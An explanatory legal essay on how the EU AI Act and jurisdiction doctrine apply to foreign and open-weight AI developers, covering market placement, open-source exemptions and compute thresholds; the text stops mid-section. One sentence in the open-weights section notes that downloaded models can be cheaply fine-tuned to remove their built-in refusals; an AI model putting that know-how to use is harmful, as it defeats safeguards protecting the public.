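# How frontier AI rules reach foreign and open-weight developers

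## Jurisdiction, open weights and the developer with no local presence

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on developers of the most capable AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The best known is the European Union's AI Act. Many of the developers work in other countries, so these laws raise the old legal question of how far a state can bind a foreign company. The problem is manageable with most companies, because a company that wants foreign customers usually ends up with an office, a contract or a bank account abroad. A developer that publishes its model as a free download may have none of these.

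The problem is pressing because the rules and many of the models come from different places. The rules come largely from the EU and from US states, where Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, see a growing number of initiatives. Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), news that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models prompted a letter from the Little Tech Association and, two days later, a joint statement on open weights and American leadership in AI.

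### Publishing weights and selling access

A trained model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a smaller amount of code for running them. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and they then determine how it behaves. A release is open-weight when outsiders can download the weights and run the model themselves. Because the term means only this, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which tracks the use of AI models in science, applies it whether or not the training data, training code and licence meet a full open-source standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the phrase "open source" for the same reason. Outsiders usually cannot rebuild an open-weight model from scratch, but they can modify it as they like.

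Most commercial developers instead sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to a server that the developer owns or rents, the model runs there, and only the answer is returned, so the weights stay with the developer. The developer also has an account and payment record for each customer, and usually a log of requests. It can quickly change the model, cut off one customer or close the service to a whole country.

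A developer can publish weights without operating in the countries where people use them. It uploads the file once, commonly to a repository such as Hugging Face, and need do nothing more. If an engineer in Lyon downloads a copy and runs it on her own machine, the developer needs no server in France, has no agreement with her beyond a standard licence, receives no money and may never learn that she exists. If it later deletes the file, she and anyone she shared it with still have their copies. Özcan and colleagues point out that a user can also fine-tune a downloaded model (train it further on new data) at little cost to get round its built-in refusals, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken those refusals by accident.

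Duties on open-weight developers are more effective when they apply before release. An order to fix or withdraw a model works well when the model is served through an API, because the developer can carry it out for every user at once. Once the weights are published, the same order affects little beyond future downloads from the original page and perhaps the next version. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models steers open-weight developers towards safeguards and documentation before release, since they can hardly monitor what happens afterwards. A licence still applies after download, but it is a weak constraint. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military users allegedly adopted its models anyway.

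For users, the same permanence looks like an advantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises states that depend on foreign AI to keep lawfully obtained weights, because a supplier can revoke access to a closed model. It adds that having the weights is not enough without the capacity to run them. This caveat also matters to regulators, because the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own. Many users therefore go through a host, a platform that stores weights for download or runs the model for customers, and hosts often have a local address.

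### Making law, judging and enforcing

Wang and colleagues observe that a model can easily cross a border even though the legality of its training or use can differ on each side, and that open weights make this problem worse. They ask how EU regulators should treat someone who fine-tunes, for a local purpose, a model whose training probably broke EU data protection law. The person the regulators can reach did not do the original training. International lawyers distinguish between three powers of a state, which makes cases like this easier to analyze.

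*The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes three kinds of jurisdiction, following the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use state power to compel compliance. Lawyers distinguish the three because each has its own limits, although some British writers treat adjudication as a kind of enforcement.

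The *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927, is still the usual starting point for questions of jurisdiction. In August 1926 a French mail steamer, the Lotus, collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. After the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, and arrested him. A Turkish criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine.

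France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The Court disagreed, holding that Turkey was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it, and found no such rule. It held that states have wide discretion to extend their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to persons and acts abroad. But in the same passage it held that, without a rule permitting it, a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State".

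Both halves of the Lotus judgment, on where a state's law can apply and where the state can enforce it, matter for AI. Had the Lotus been bound for Marseille, Turkish law would still have applied to the lieutenant, but the Turkish police could not have arrested him. Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, which Turkey was said to have used, included this limit: a foreigner who harmed a Turkish subject abroad was punishable provided that he was arrested in Turkey. Similarly, a state's law may apply to a weights-only developer, meaning one that publishes weights and has no staff, assets, service or paying customers in that state, but the state has nothing within its territory to enforce the law against.

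Lawyers have since somewhat narrowed states' freedom to apply their laws abroad. According to the Restatement, customary international law now allows a state to prescribe rules where there is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. States still have wide latitude under this test. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) concedes that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to extend their laws abroad, despite the practice's associations with empire.

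A court must also have jurisdiction over a developer before it can hear a claim. In Europe, claimants must generally sue a defendant where it is domiciled, with a number of exceptions. US courts consider whether a foreign defendant has sufficient contacts with the country. It is unsettled whether international law adds further limits. The Restatement says that, immunities aside, it generally does not, while Ryngaert thinks it at least potentially does. For a claim against a developer with no local contacts, the domestic tests will probably be the first obstacle. A claimant who meets them and wins must still get the judgment enforced.

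### Territory, effects and targeting

Territory is the plainest link between a state and a foreign developer. Section 408 of the Restatement, reproduced on the H2O casebook page *Territorial Principle*, recognises a state's authority over persons, property and conduct within its territory. In *Lotus*, the Court stretched this a little by treating the Turkish vessel as equivalent to Turkish soil. An office, a server or a salesperson in the country fits the principle easily, but a file that a resident has downloaded fits less well. Ryngaert objects that the Restatement makes territory look sufficient in itself, when some territorial links are too tenuous to count. He doubts, for instance, that clearing a dollar payment through a US bank account should bring the transaction under US law. A single download in Lyon seems similarly tenuous, though a few million downloads might not.

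Under the effects doctrine in section 409, a state may prescribe law for conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory, wherever the conduct took place. Competition authorities use this doctrine most. The European Commission fined a group of airlines a total of €776 million for coordinating their fuel and security surcharges on air freight between 1999 and 2006. It imposed the fines in a 2017 decision that replaced an annulled one from 2010. Part of the case concerned freight flown into Europe from elsewhere. According to *Final boarding call*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, the airlines argued that they had made almost all of those sales outside the European Economic Area, so nobody had carried out the cartel inside it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 26 February 2026 in *Airfreight cartel* (2026). Carrying out the conduct in Europe is one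 ground for jurisdiction, but effects there are sufficient on their own if they are "foreseeable, immediate and substantial".

Under that three-part test, a laboratory that offers a popular model to the whole world can hardly claim to be surprised that Germans use it. A particular harm is harder to foresee and less directly tied to the release. Wang and colleagues describe how other people adapt general-purpose models and build them into products, often for uses the developer could not have predicted, which lengthens the distance between the developer's work and the eventual damage. An airline's surcharge reaches a shipper's bill much more directly. Apart from the doctrine, there is a practical difference, because airlines that fly cargo into Europe have business there to protect and a model developer may not.

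Under an effects test, several states can claim the right to regulate the same act, so some US courts weighed the interests of the states involved before applying American antitrust law. The 1987 Restatement treated this reasonableness requirement as international law, but its successor treats it as a way of interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert accepts that state practice is too limited to make reasonableness a customary rule, but he would derive a similar requirement from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. A developer can therefore argue that a foreign AI law overreaches, but the argument is not very dependable.

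Targeting is a narrower test, met only when a business directs its offer at people in a given territory. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained it in *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), two joined cases about which country's courts should hear a consumer dispute. One consumer had found a freighter voyage on an intermediary's website, and the other, who lived in Germany, had booked an Austrian hotel online. The Court held that the trader must have shown an intention to do business with consumers in the country, and that having a website accessible there is not enough. A trader shows that intention by naming the country as a market or by paying a search engine to bring in customers from there. Other possible evidence includes international dialling codes, a foreign or neutral domain name, a clientele described as international, and a language or currency not generally used in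 the trader's own country.

The same test applies to online shops. A Polish shop that sells in Polish and in złoty does not target Germany merely because Germans can open its page. It very likely does if it adds a German version, prices in euros and buys search advertising in Germany. But these are signs of a seller looking for customers. A page that offers free weights to everyone names no country or currency, and a regulator could point to little more than a neutral ".com" address or a note that the model handles German well. The judgment also concerns only consumer contracts, and a legislature is free to choose a wider test for AI.

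Some legislatures avoid the argument about regulating foreign conduct by attaching duties to the local market. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes the European Parliament's call for the EU to bar models from its market if they do not respect EU copyright rules, wherever they were trained. This would set a condition of entry without regulating the training abroad. The call has no legal force, and its compatibility with world trade law is an open question. The AI Act likewise ties its duties for model providers to placing a model on the EU market. Such conditions work best where the state can control entry to its market, which it may not be able to do when a model is downloaded.

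### Three developers and four questions

Three imaginary developers, all based abroad and all with a model powerful enough to attract the duties, bring out the difference.

The *API seller* keeps its weights private and sells access to customers in the regulating country. It may have no office there, but it has contracts and income to lose, and it can alter or switch off its service on request.

The *mixed developer* publishes its weights and also sells services in the country, perhaps a hosted version of the same model. An authority can use the paid business as leverage, even over the free release, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Unlike the API seller, the mixed developer can close its local business and keep its local users by leaving the weights online.

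The *weights-only developer* has already arrived at that position, or began there.

Whether a rule gets anywhere with any of them depends on four questions, best asked in this order:

1. Does the rule, on its own wording, cover the developer?
2. Is anyone in the territory answerable for the developer, such as a subsidiary or an appointed representative?
3. If not, can an authority make somebody else act, such as a host, a cloud company, a public purchaser or the developer's own government?
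4. If the developer breaks the rule, can an authority collect a sanction?

The first question is about jurisdiction to prescribe, and a legislature can make the answer yes by drafting the law broadly. Broad drafting helps much less with the other questions, which depend on who and what the government can reach. If the answer to the first question is no, that usually settles the matter, except that a government can still refuse to buy or use a model even when no duty covers the company that made it.

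## When publishing weights counts as placing a model on the EU market

Whether the EU's AI Act covers the foreign developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products) depends on whether the developer has placed that model on the EU market. A developer that sells API access to European customers can hardly deny having done so. For a developer that only publishes weights, the answer depends on how a few definitions apply to a free file on a foreign server. EU legislators took those definitions from product law, which usually deals with physical goods.

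### The definitions in order

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. A Canadian company that wants to avoid the Act therefore has to argue that it is not a "provider" or that it has not placed anything on the Union market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the AI Act's definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first "making available" of the model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity"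 for distribution or use on the Union market, whether or not anyone pays.

A foreign developer therefore falls under the rules for models when all of the following are true:

1. The model is general-purpose.
2. The developer trained it or had someone train it.
3. The developer releases it under its own name or trademark.
4. The release supplies the model for distribution or use on the Union market.
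5. The developer makes the release in the course of a commercial activity.

The dispute over a published large language model is whether the laboratory supplied it on the Union market and in the course of a commercial activity. Few laboratories would deny that the model is general-purpose, that they trained it or that it carries their name. A laboratory that charges nothing can still place a model on the market, because Article 3(10) covers free supply.

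Under Article 3(9), a model is placed on the market when it is first made available there, and that date determines when its provider must comply. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a provider that placed its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that released one later had to comply from the day of release.

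Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, gives direct download as an example of how a model can reach the market, along with libraries, APIs and physical copies. The recital does not settle whether the developer must have intended the download for people in the EU, and recitals do not bind a court in the way the articles do.

### Why the "output" clause does not cover a bare model

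Article 2(1)(c) of the Act can apply even when a system is not placed on the EU market. The clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers and deployers in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is, roughly, anyone who uses an AI system for work. A recruitment agency in New York that ranks applicants with AI software and sends the ranking to a client in Milan could fall under this clause without supplying any software in Europe.

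Article 2(1)(c) covers only AI systems, so it doesn't necessarily catch a developer whose model drafts letters in Milan every day. Article 2(1)(a) names both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A court would find it hard to read models into Article 2(1)(c) when the legislators had named them a few lines earlier and left them out here.

The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, complain that the line between the two is uncertain because the Act defines a system so broadly. A file of weights alone is still a very clear case of a model. A developer that publishes nothing else is outside Article 2(1)(c), no matter how many Europeans use the model's output, and comes under the Act only if it has placed the model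 on the Union market.

Wernick and Meding think a website demo may count as an AI system. If a developer adds a page for chatting with the model and people in the EU use the answers, Article 2(1)(c) may apply to the demo. The chat page may also count as placing the model itself on the market, because the Commission's guidelines list web chatbots as an example of this.

### The Commission's guidelines

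The Commission's July 2025 guidelines bind neither providers nor the Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively. But only the Commission can enforce the duties on model providers, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A developer that reads the Act more narrowly than the Commission should expect to defend its reading in court.

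The Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose mainly by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The indicative threshold is 10^23 operations for a model that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with one billion parameters therefore crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 30 billion parameters after about 560 billion tokens. The Act also has a stricter class, models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it above 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold.

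The threshold is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a smaller model that is good at many things can meet it. Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had used 10^22. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold because it came to see several of the smaller models it had used as reference points as "unrepresentative" of what the Act should cover. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research.

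The guidelines list nine ways of placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary distribution channels, such as a software library, an API, a cloud service, a mobile app or a copy on a customer's own machines, but one covers internal use. A company that never distributes its model still places it on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) gives the example of a financial technology company whose staff use its own model for investment recommendations.

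For open weights, the relevant example of placing a model on the market is uploading it to a public catalogue, hub or repository "for direct download on the Union market". In a separate example, a company that develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by someone else is the provider.

The phrase about direct download may cover any upload that people in the EU can download, or only an upload intended for them. The European Commission's question-and-answer page suggests the wider meaning. It describes placing on the market as "first availability on the Union market", including by download, and does not mention commercial activity. The guidelines, however, add that each example needs a case-by-case assessment, in line with the Act's definitions and the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules.

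The Commission considers a model placed on the Union market even when it arrives inside another company's product. If the Toronto company supplies its model to a software firm in Boston, and that firm sells a product containing it in Spain, the Commission treats the Toronto company as the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe. If the Toronto company clearly and unequivocally excludes the Union market, the Boston firm becomes the model's provider instead. Weil therefore advises US developers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts.

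This rule fits the wording of Article 3(3) rather badly, because the Article defines a provider as someone who both develops a model (or commissions it) and places it on the market. In the example, if the Toronto developer excludes the EU, the Boston seller becomes the provider of a model it neither developed nor commissioned. The Commission justifies the rule as a way to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the Union complies with the Act. The Court may accept that justification, but a developer would have a reasonable argument against it.

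None of this seems to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions guidelines on general-purpose models from April and July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 edition. The list of Commission guidelines in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which runs to 20 July 2026, includes only the 2025 edition. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did amend the Act itself. Its changes include postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems and banning systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown reports no change to the placement test, and *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the article updated for the Omnibus, has the same wording as before in both the placement and output clauses.

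### Available in the EU or aimed at it

When anyone in the world can download a model's weights, "supply on the Union market" can be read in two ways. On the *availability reading*, a developer supplies the model on that market if people in the EU can download the weights. On the *targeting reading*, the developer must also have directed the release at the Union as part of a commercial activity.

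Laboratories will rarely fall outside the Act just because their activity is not commercial. As Wernick and Meding summarise the Blue Guide, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context, which depends on factors such as how regularly the goods are supplied, what they are like and what the supplier intends. A non-profit can meet the test, but a charity or hobbyist that supplies something occasionally does not. Wernick and Meding think the term is very broad in the AI Act and covers anything people do in a professional context, partly because the Act expressly allows a public authority to be a provider. A company that publishes a new model every few months and sells hosted access to it at home would struggle to argue that its activity is not commercial. On its face, Article 3(10) does not require any of the revenue to come from Europe.

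The Act's treatment of open-source models is also evidence against a general exemption for free releases. It excuses providers of some free and open-source models from certain duties, including the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the Union. Excusing non-EU providers from that duty would be pointless if their free releases could never count as placing a model on the EU market. The Act therefore implies that some of these releases count, but it does not indicate whether they must be aimed at Europe.

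Neither Article 2(1)(a) nor the definitions mention targeting, so the case for requiring it rests on other EU law. Under Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, someone who offers a product for sale online makes it available on the Union market if the offer targets end users in the Union. An offer does so when the seller directs its activities, by any means, to a member state. The Regulation defines "making available" in almost the same words as the AI Act, and a developer can argue that the term should have the same meaning in both. The analogy is imperfect because Article 6 concerns offers for sale, and Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies the 2019 Regulation to AI systems without mentioning models.

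The Court of Justice has also refused several times to treat accessibility as enough. It did so for consumer contracts in *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), L'Oréal objected to eBay listings for goods still outside Europe. The Court held that EU trade mark law applied if the offers targeted consumers in the EU. It did not accept that a site targeted them merely because they could open it, since EU law would then cover sites plainly meant for other countries. In judging whether an offer targeted a territory, the Court gave particular importance to where the seller was willing to send the goods.

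This emphasis on delivery is awkward for a developer of open weights. A shopper in Lyon may be able to view an ordinary online shop's page but not have the product delivered. Weights, however, can be downloaded directly from the page, so a developer that doesn't restrict downloads is in effect willing to deliver to every member state. A court that followed *L'Oréal* closely might find targeting on that ground alone.

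*Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012) is probably the closest precedent, and it favours the developer. A German company kept live football data on servers outside the United Kingdom, and people in the UK received the data on their computers through betting sites. Delivery was as immediate as a download of weights, but the Court looked for evidence that the company had intended to target the UK public before it would treat the act of sending the data as taking place there. Possible evidence included the data's coverage of English matches and the company's contracts with betting firms that served British customers. However, the case concerned database rights and which member state an infringement had happened in, not whether a product could escape the EU's safety rules altogether.

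A court would dislike the results of either reading. If availability is enough, almost any model published online is on the Union market, and a developer anywhere in the world comes under EU law unless it opts out. If targeting is necessary, millions of Europeans could be running a model that has no provider in the Act's sense, simply because its page never mentions Europe. In *L'Oréal*, the Court similarly observed that EU rules would lose much of their effect if online sellers could avoid them by keeping their goods abroad.

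Given this record, the Court will probably require more than a working download link, but perhaps not much more. A launch post that advertises the model's ability in French and German, or a partnership with a European company, would likely be enough. Laboratories that want as many users as possible tend to produce this kind of evidence unintentionally. A developer that uploads the weights, describes them plainly and does nothing else has the best case for falling outside the Act, but the Commission has given no sign of accepting that argument.

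### Research models and the moment of publication

Some developers will argue instead that their release was research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

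The exceptions in Article 2(8) and Article 3(63) protect work inside a laboratory much better than they protect publication, because by their wording they end when a model is placed on the market. If uploading weights counts as placement, a laboratory that trains a model in March and uploads its weights in April is exempt only until the upload.

Article 2(6) does not end at placement in the same way, but Wernick and Meding still read it narrowly. It applies only if someone puts the system or model into service, which they think covers use within the institution or by a direct research partner, but not release to the public. The "sole purpose" requirement is also hard to reconcile with a licence that lets anyone build a business on the model. The Act defines putting into service only for AI systems, so it is unclear how a model on its own could qualify.

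The underlying issue is whether publishing a model is part of doing research. Major machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to publish their code and models, and Wernick and Meding accept that uploading could be seen as integral to research. But they think it may fall outside, since dictionaries define research as systematic investigation and a scientist can finish an investigation without uploading anything. This is a weak basis for a legal conclusion, because other scientists often cannot check a result without the model. They also acknowledge counterarguments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom. Under the AI Act's recitals, the Act should not undermine research (recital 25), and the duties on model providers do not extend to people who develop models for scientific purposes (recital 109). Wernick and Meding reply that the legislators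 protected scientific freedom through specific exceptions, which do not cover everything scientists do.

The guidelines, which came out after their paper, do not settle the matter. The Commission's footnote on unrepresentative models suggests that it has little interest in pursuing university groups, but the footnote explains a threshold and exempts nobody. It would help a company's research unit even less.

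Wernick and Meding advise researchers to state that a model is for scientific use only and to make people who download it agree to this, though they concede that the approach works poorly for general-purpose models. Freshfields explains that the Commission does not accept a research-only licence as free and open-source. A developer that uses such a licence and then fails to qualify for the research exemption would therefore also lose the relief that the Act gives to open-source models.

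### One release, with the facts changed

Suppose the Toronto company trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. It uploads the weights to a repository in the United States under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The model card, the page that describes the model, is in English. The company has no office, customers or service in the EU.

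The training compute is thirty times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and less than a third of the one for systemic risk. The company trained the model, put its own name on it and publishes models as part of its business. The upload has placed the model on the Union market if availability is enough, but probably has not if targeting is necessary. English is the company's own language, the model card names no country, and the MIT licence permits use everywhere, so there is little sign of interest in Europe in particular.

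The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the rest.

| Changed fact | If availability is enough | If targeting is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds German and French model cards | Placement | Probably placement |
| The company is in Hangzhou and still writes the card in English | Placement | Slightly more likely than before, since a foreign language suggests an international audience |
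| The company also sells API access to the model in Spain | Placement | Placement, through the API |
| The licence clearly excludes the EU | Doubtful while the file remains downloadable there | Almost certainly no placement |
| Training took 5 × 10^22 operations | Probably not a general-purpose model | Probably not a general-purpose model |
| Training took 2 × 10^25 operations | Placement, with the stricter duties and no open-source relief | Probably no placement, as before |
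| A hobbyist made the release | Probably no commercial activity | Probably no commercial activity |

It is unclear whether publishing weights under a licence that excludes the EU counts as placing the model on the EU market. The Commission wrote its rule on exclusions for models that reach Europe inside another company's product, and its guidelines do not discuss weights that Europeans can download directly but have no permission to use. The definition of making available requires supply for use on the Union market, which favours the developer, but a regulator might reasonably ask why the developer left the download open.

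If a university group releases the weights alongside a paper, the research exclusions and the meaning of "commercial activity" matter more than the two readings. The group is in a reasonably good position if it worked alone, but a group that trained a model of this size may well have had an industrial partner. Wernick and Meding point out that researchers in such partnerships cannot easily foresee when scientific research turns into product development.

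What downstream firms do can also change the analysis. Suppose a firm in Lyon downloads the Toronto weights and builds them into a customer-service product. Under the guidelines, a developer that first makes its model available to a firm on the Union market is the provider of the model, and the Lyon firm is at most the provider of its own AI system. On the targeting reading, the Toronto company could object that the Lyon firm took the weights on its own initiative. The Commission's rule for the Boston firm does not quite fit this case, because it concerns a model transferred outside the Union.

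If the Lyon firm retrains the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version, under the Commission's indicative test, only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here the threshold is 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the firm can neither get the original compute figure from the Toronto developer nor estimate it, it must use a third of 10^23 operations instead, a threshold thirty times lower. Either way, its duties as provider would cover only the modification.

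Finally, suppose the Toronto company learns of these rules a week after the release and deletes the file. If the upload was a placement, deleting the file would probably not undo it. Under Article 3(9), placement occurs when the model is first made available on the Union market, and that has already happened.

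## Duties of foreign providers and the requirement of a local representative

A foreign developer that has placed a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties as one based in the EU. It must usually also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU whom the authorities can contact about the model. The AI Act waives this requirement and some of the other duties for free and open-source models that are not classed as posing systemic risk. A developer of open weights therefore needs to know whether its licence qualifies and how much computation it used to train the model.

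### The duties and the open-source exemptions

Article 53 imposes four main duties on every provider, and the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments to the Act, shows no change to them. The provider must:

- write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
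- inform companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems about its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 53(3) adds a general duty to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, and its duties are "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54 (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

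| Duty | Other model outside the systemic-risk class | Qualifying open-source model outside it | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
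| Representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain the exemptions partly by the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and partly by their transparency. Anyone can inspect a published model, so a separate file for the authorities adds less. The Commission keeps the copyright policy and training summary requirements because weights reveal little about the training data. This reasoning justifies the documentation exemption well but the representative exemption rather badly, because inspecting a published model doesn't give a regulator anyone to contact.

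The surviving duties still take effort to meet. EU copyright law lets rightsholders reserve their works against text and data mining, automated analysis that includes collecting text for training. Providers must identify and comply with these reservations. A Toronto laboratory that ignored them while collecting its data cannot fix this by writing a policy on the day of release. For models placed on the market before August 2025, the Commission does not require retraining or the removal of learned material where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but the provider must disclose and justify the gap.

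The training summary was also among the first duties the AI Office formally checked. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent requests in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks.

### What counts as free and open-source

The exemptions apply only to models whose licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute them. A licence that withholds any one of these rights disqualifies the model, even if its weights can be downloaded. The European Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include a ban on redistribution, a requirement for a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, and a requirement for one once a product has more than a set number of monthly users.

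The licence may require credit for the authors, or require people to share modified versions on similar terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single out groups of users. A narrow ban on using the model to design weapons would probably be acceptable, but a long acceptable-use policy that covers any use the developer finds embarrassing might not be.

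The developer may also verify users' identities before a download, but it may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. A developer that bars Europeans from using its model, hoping to stay off the EU market, therefore probably cannot also argue that the model is free and open-source. If a court then decides that the model reached the market anyway, the developer will have to meet the full set of duties.

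The developer must also not monetise the model, which the Commission takes to mean more than not charging for a download. A model fails the test if it is free for academics but not for companies, or if users must buy support to get it. It also fails if it is available only on the developer's own website and that site shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. But the Commission accepts optional paid services, including premium versions with advanced features, if the model itself remains freely usable.

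The rule on optional services matters for developers that publish weights and also sell a hosted version. If customers can run the weights elsewhere, the hosted version looks like an optional service. A company in Hangzhou could then sell API access throughout Europe without appointing a representative, if the model is open and outside the systemic-risk class. The guidelines don't cover this exact case, and the Commission might argue that the exemption should cover only the free release. The Act's wording favours the company, since it exempts providers of models "released under a free and open-source licence" without limiting the exemption to the free release.

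Finally, the developer must publish the weights, information about the model's architecture, and information about its use. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limits, and what people need to integrate it. A careful model card would contain most of this. Publishing only the weights would not qualify, even under a permissive licence such as MIT.

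### How a model loses the exemptions

The exemptions from documentation and representation end when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that passes the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

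The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without new legislation by the Parliament and Council. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. A higher threshold would spare many ordinary developers the Article 55 duties. A less discussed effect is that some foreign open-weight developers would no longer need a representative.

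A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve the hardware in advance. A notification may therefore be due months before the model is publicly known. A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute, but it bears the burden of proof and must fulfill the duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to reduce the risk, not as evidence that the model belongs in a lower class.

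A model can also cross the threshold after release. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Suppose a developer publishes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer now needs documentation and a representative, though it needed neither at first. Article 54 requires the developer to appoint the representative before placing the model on the market. That is no longer possible, so presumably the developer must appoint one as soon as it can.

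By designating a model, the Commission can apply the stricter duties to it even if it was trained with little compute. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. This power is relevant to distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. The Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model, so a distilled model can be very capable for its counted compute. However, two of the designation criteria in Annex XIII are hard to apply to developers that release only weights. They concern the numbers of registered business users and registered end users, and someone who downloads a file may not be registered with anyone. The Commission would have to rely on the other criteria, such as the model's size and benchmark results.

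For open-weight models, the Article 55 duties to test the model and guard it against theft matter mainly before release. Theft hardly matters once anyone can download the weights, although the Commission counts a stolen copy as a serious incident. The duty to report incidents continues after release, but the developer would often learn about an incident from news reports.

### Estimating compute from outside

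For a developer just below 10^25 operations, the estimate decides whether anyone in the EU has to represent it. The European Commission gives the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token for some dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many large open-weight models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for a given token. The natural adaptation is to count the active parameters only:

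training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

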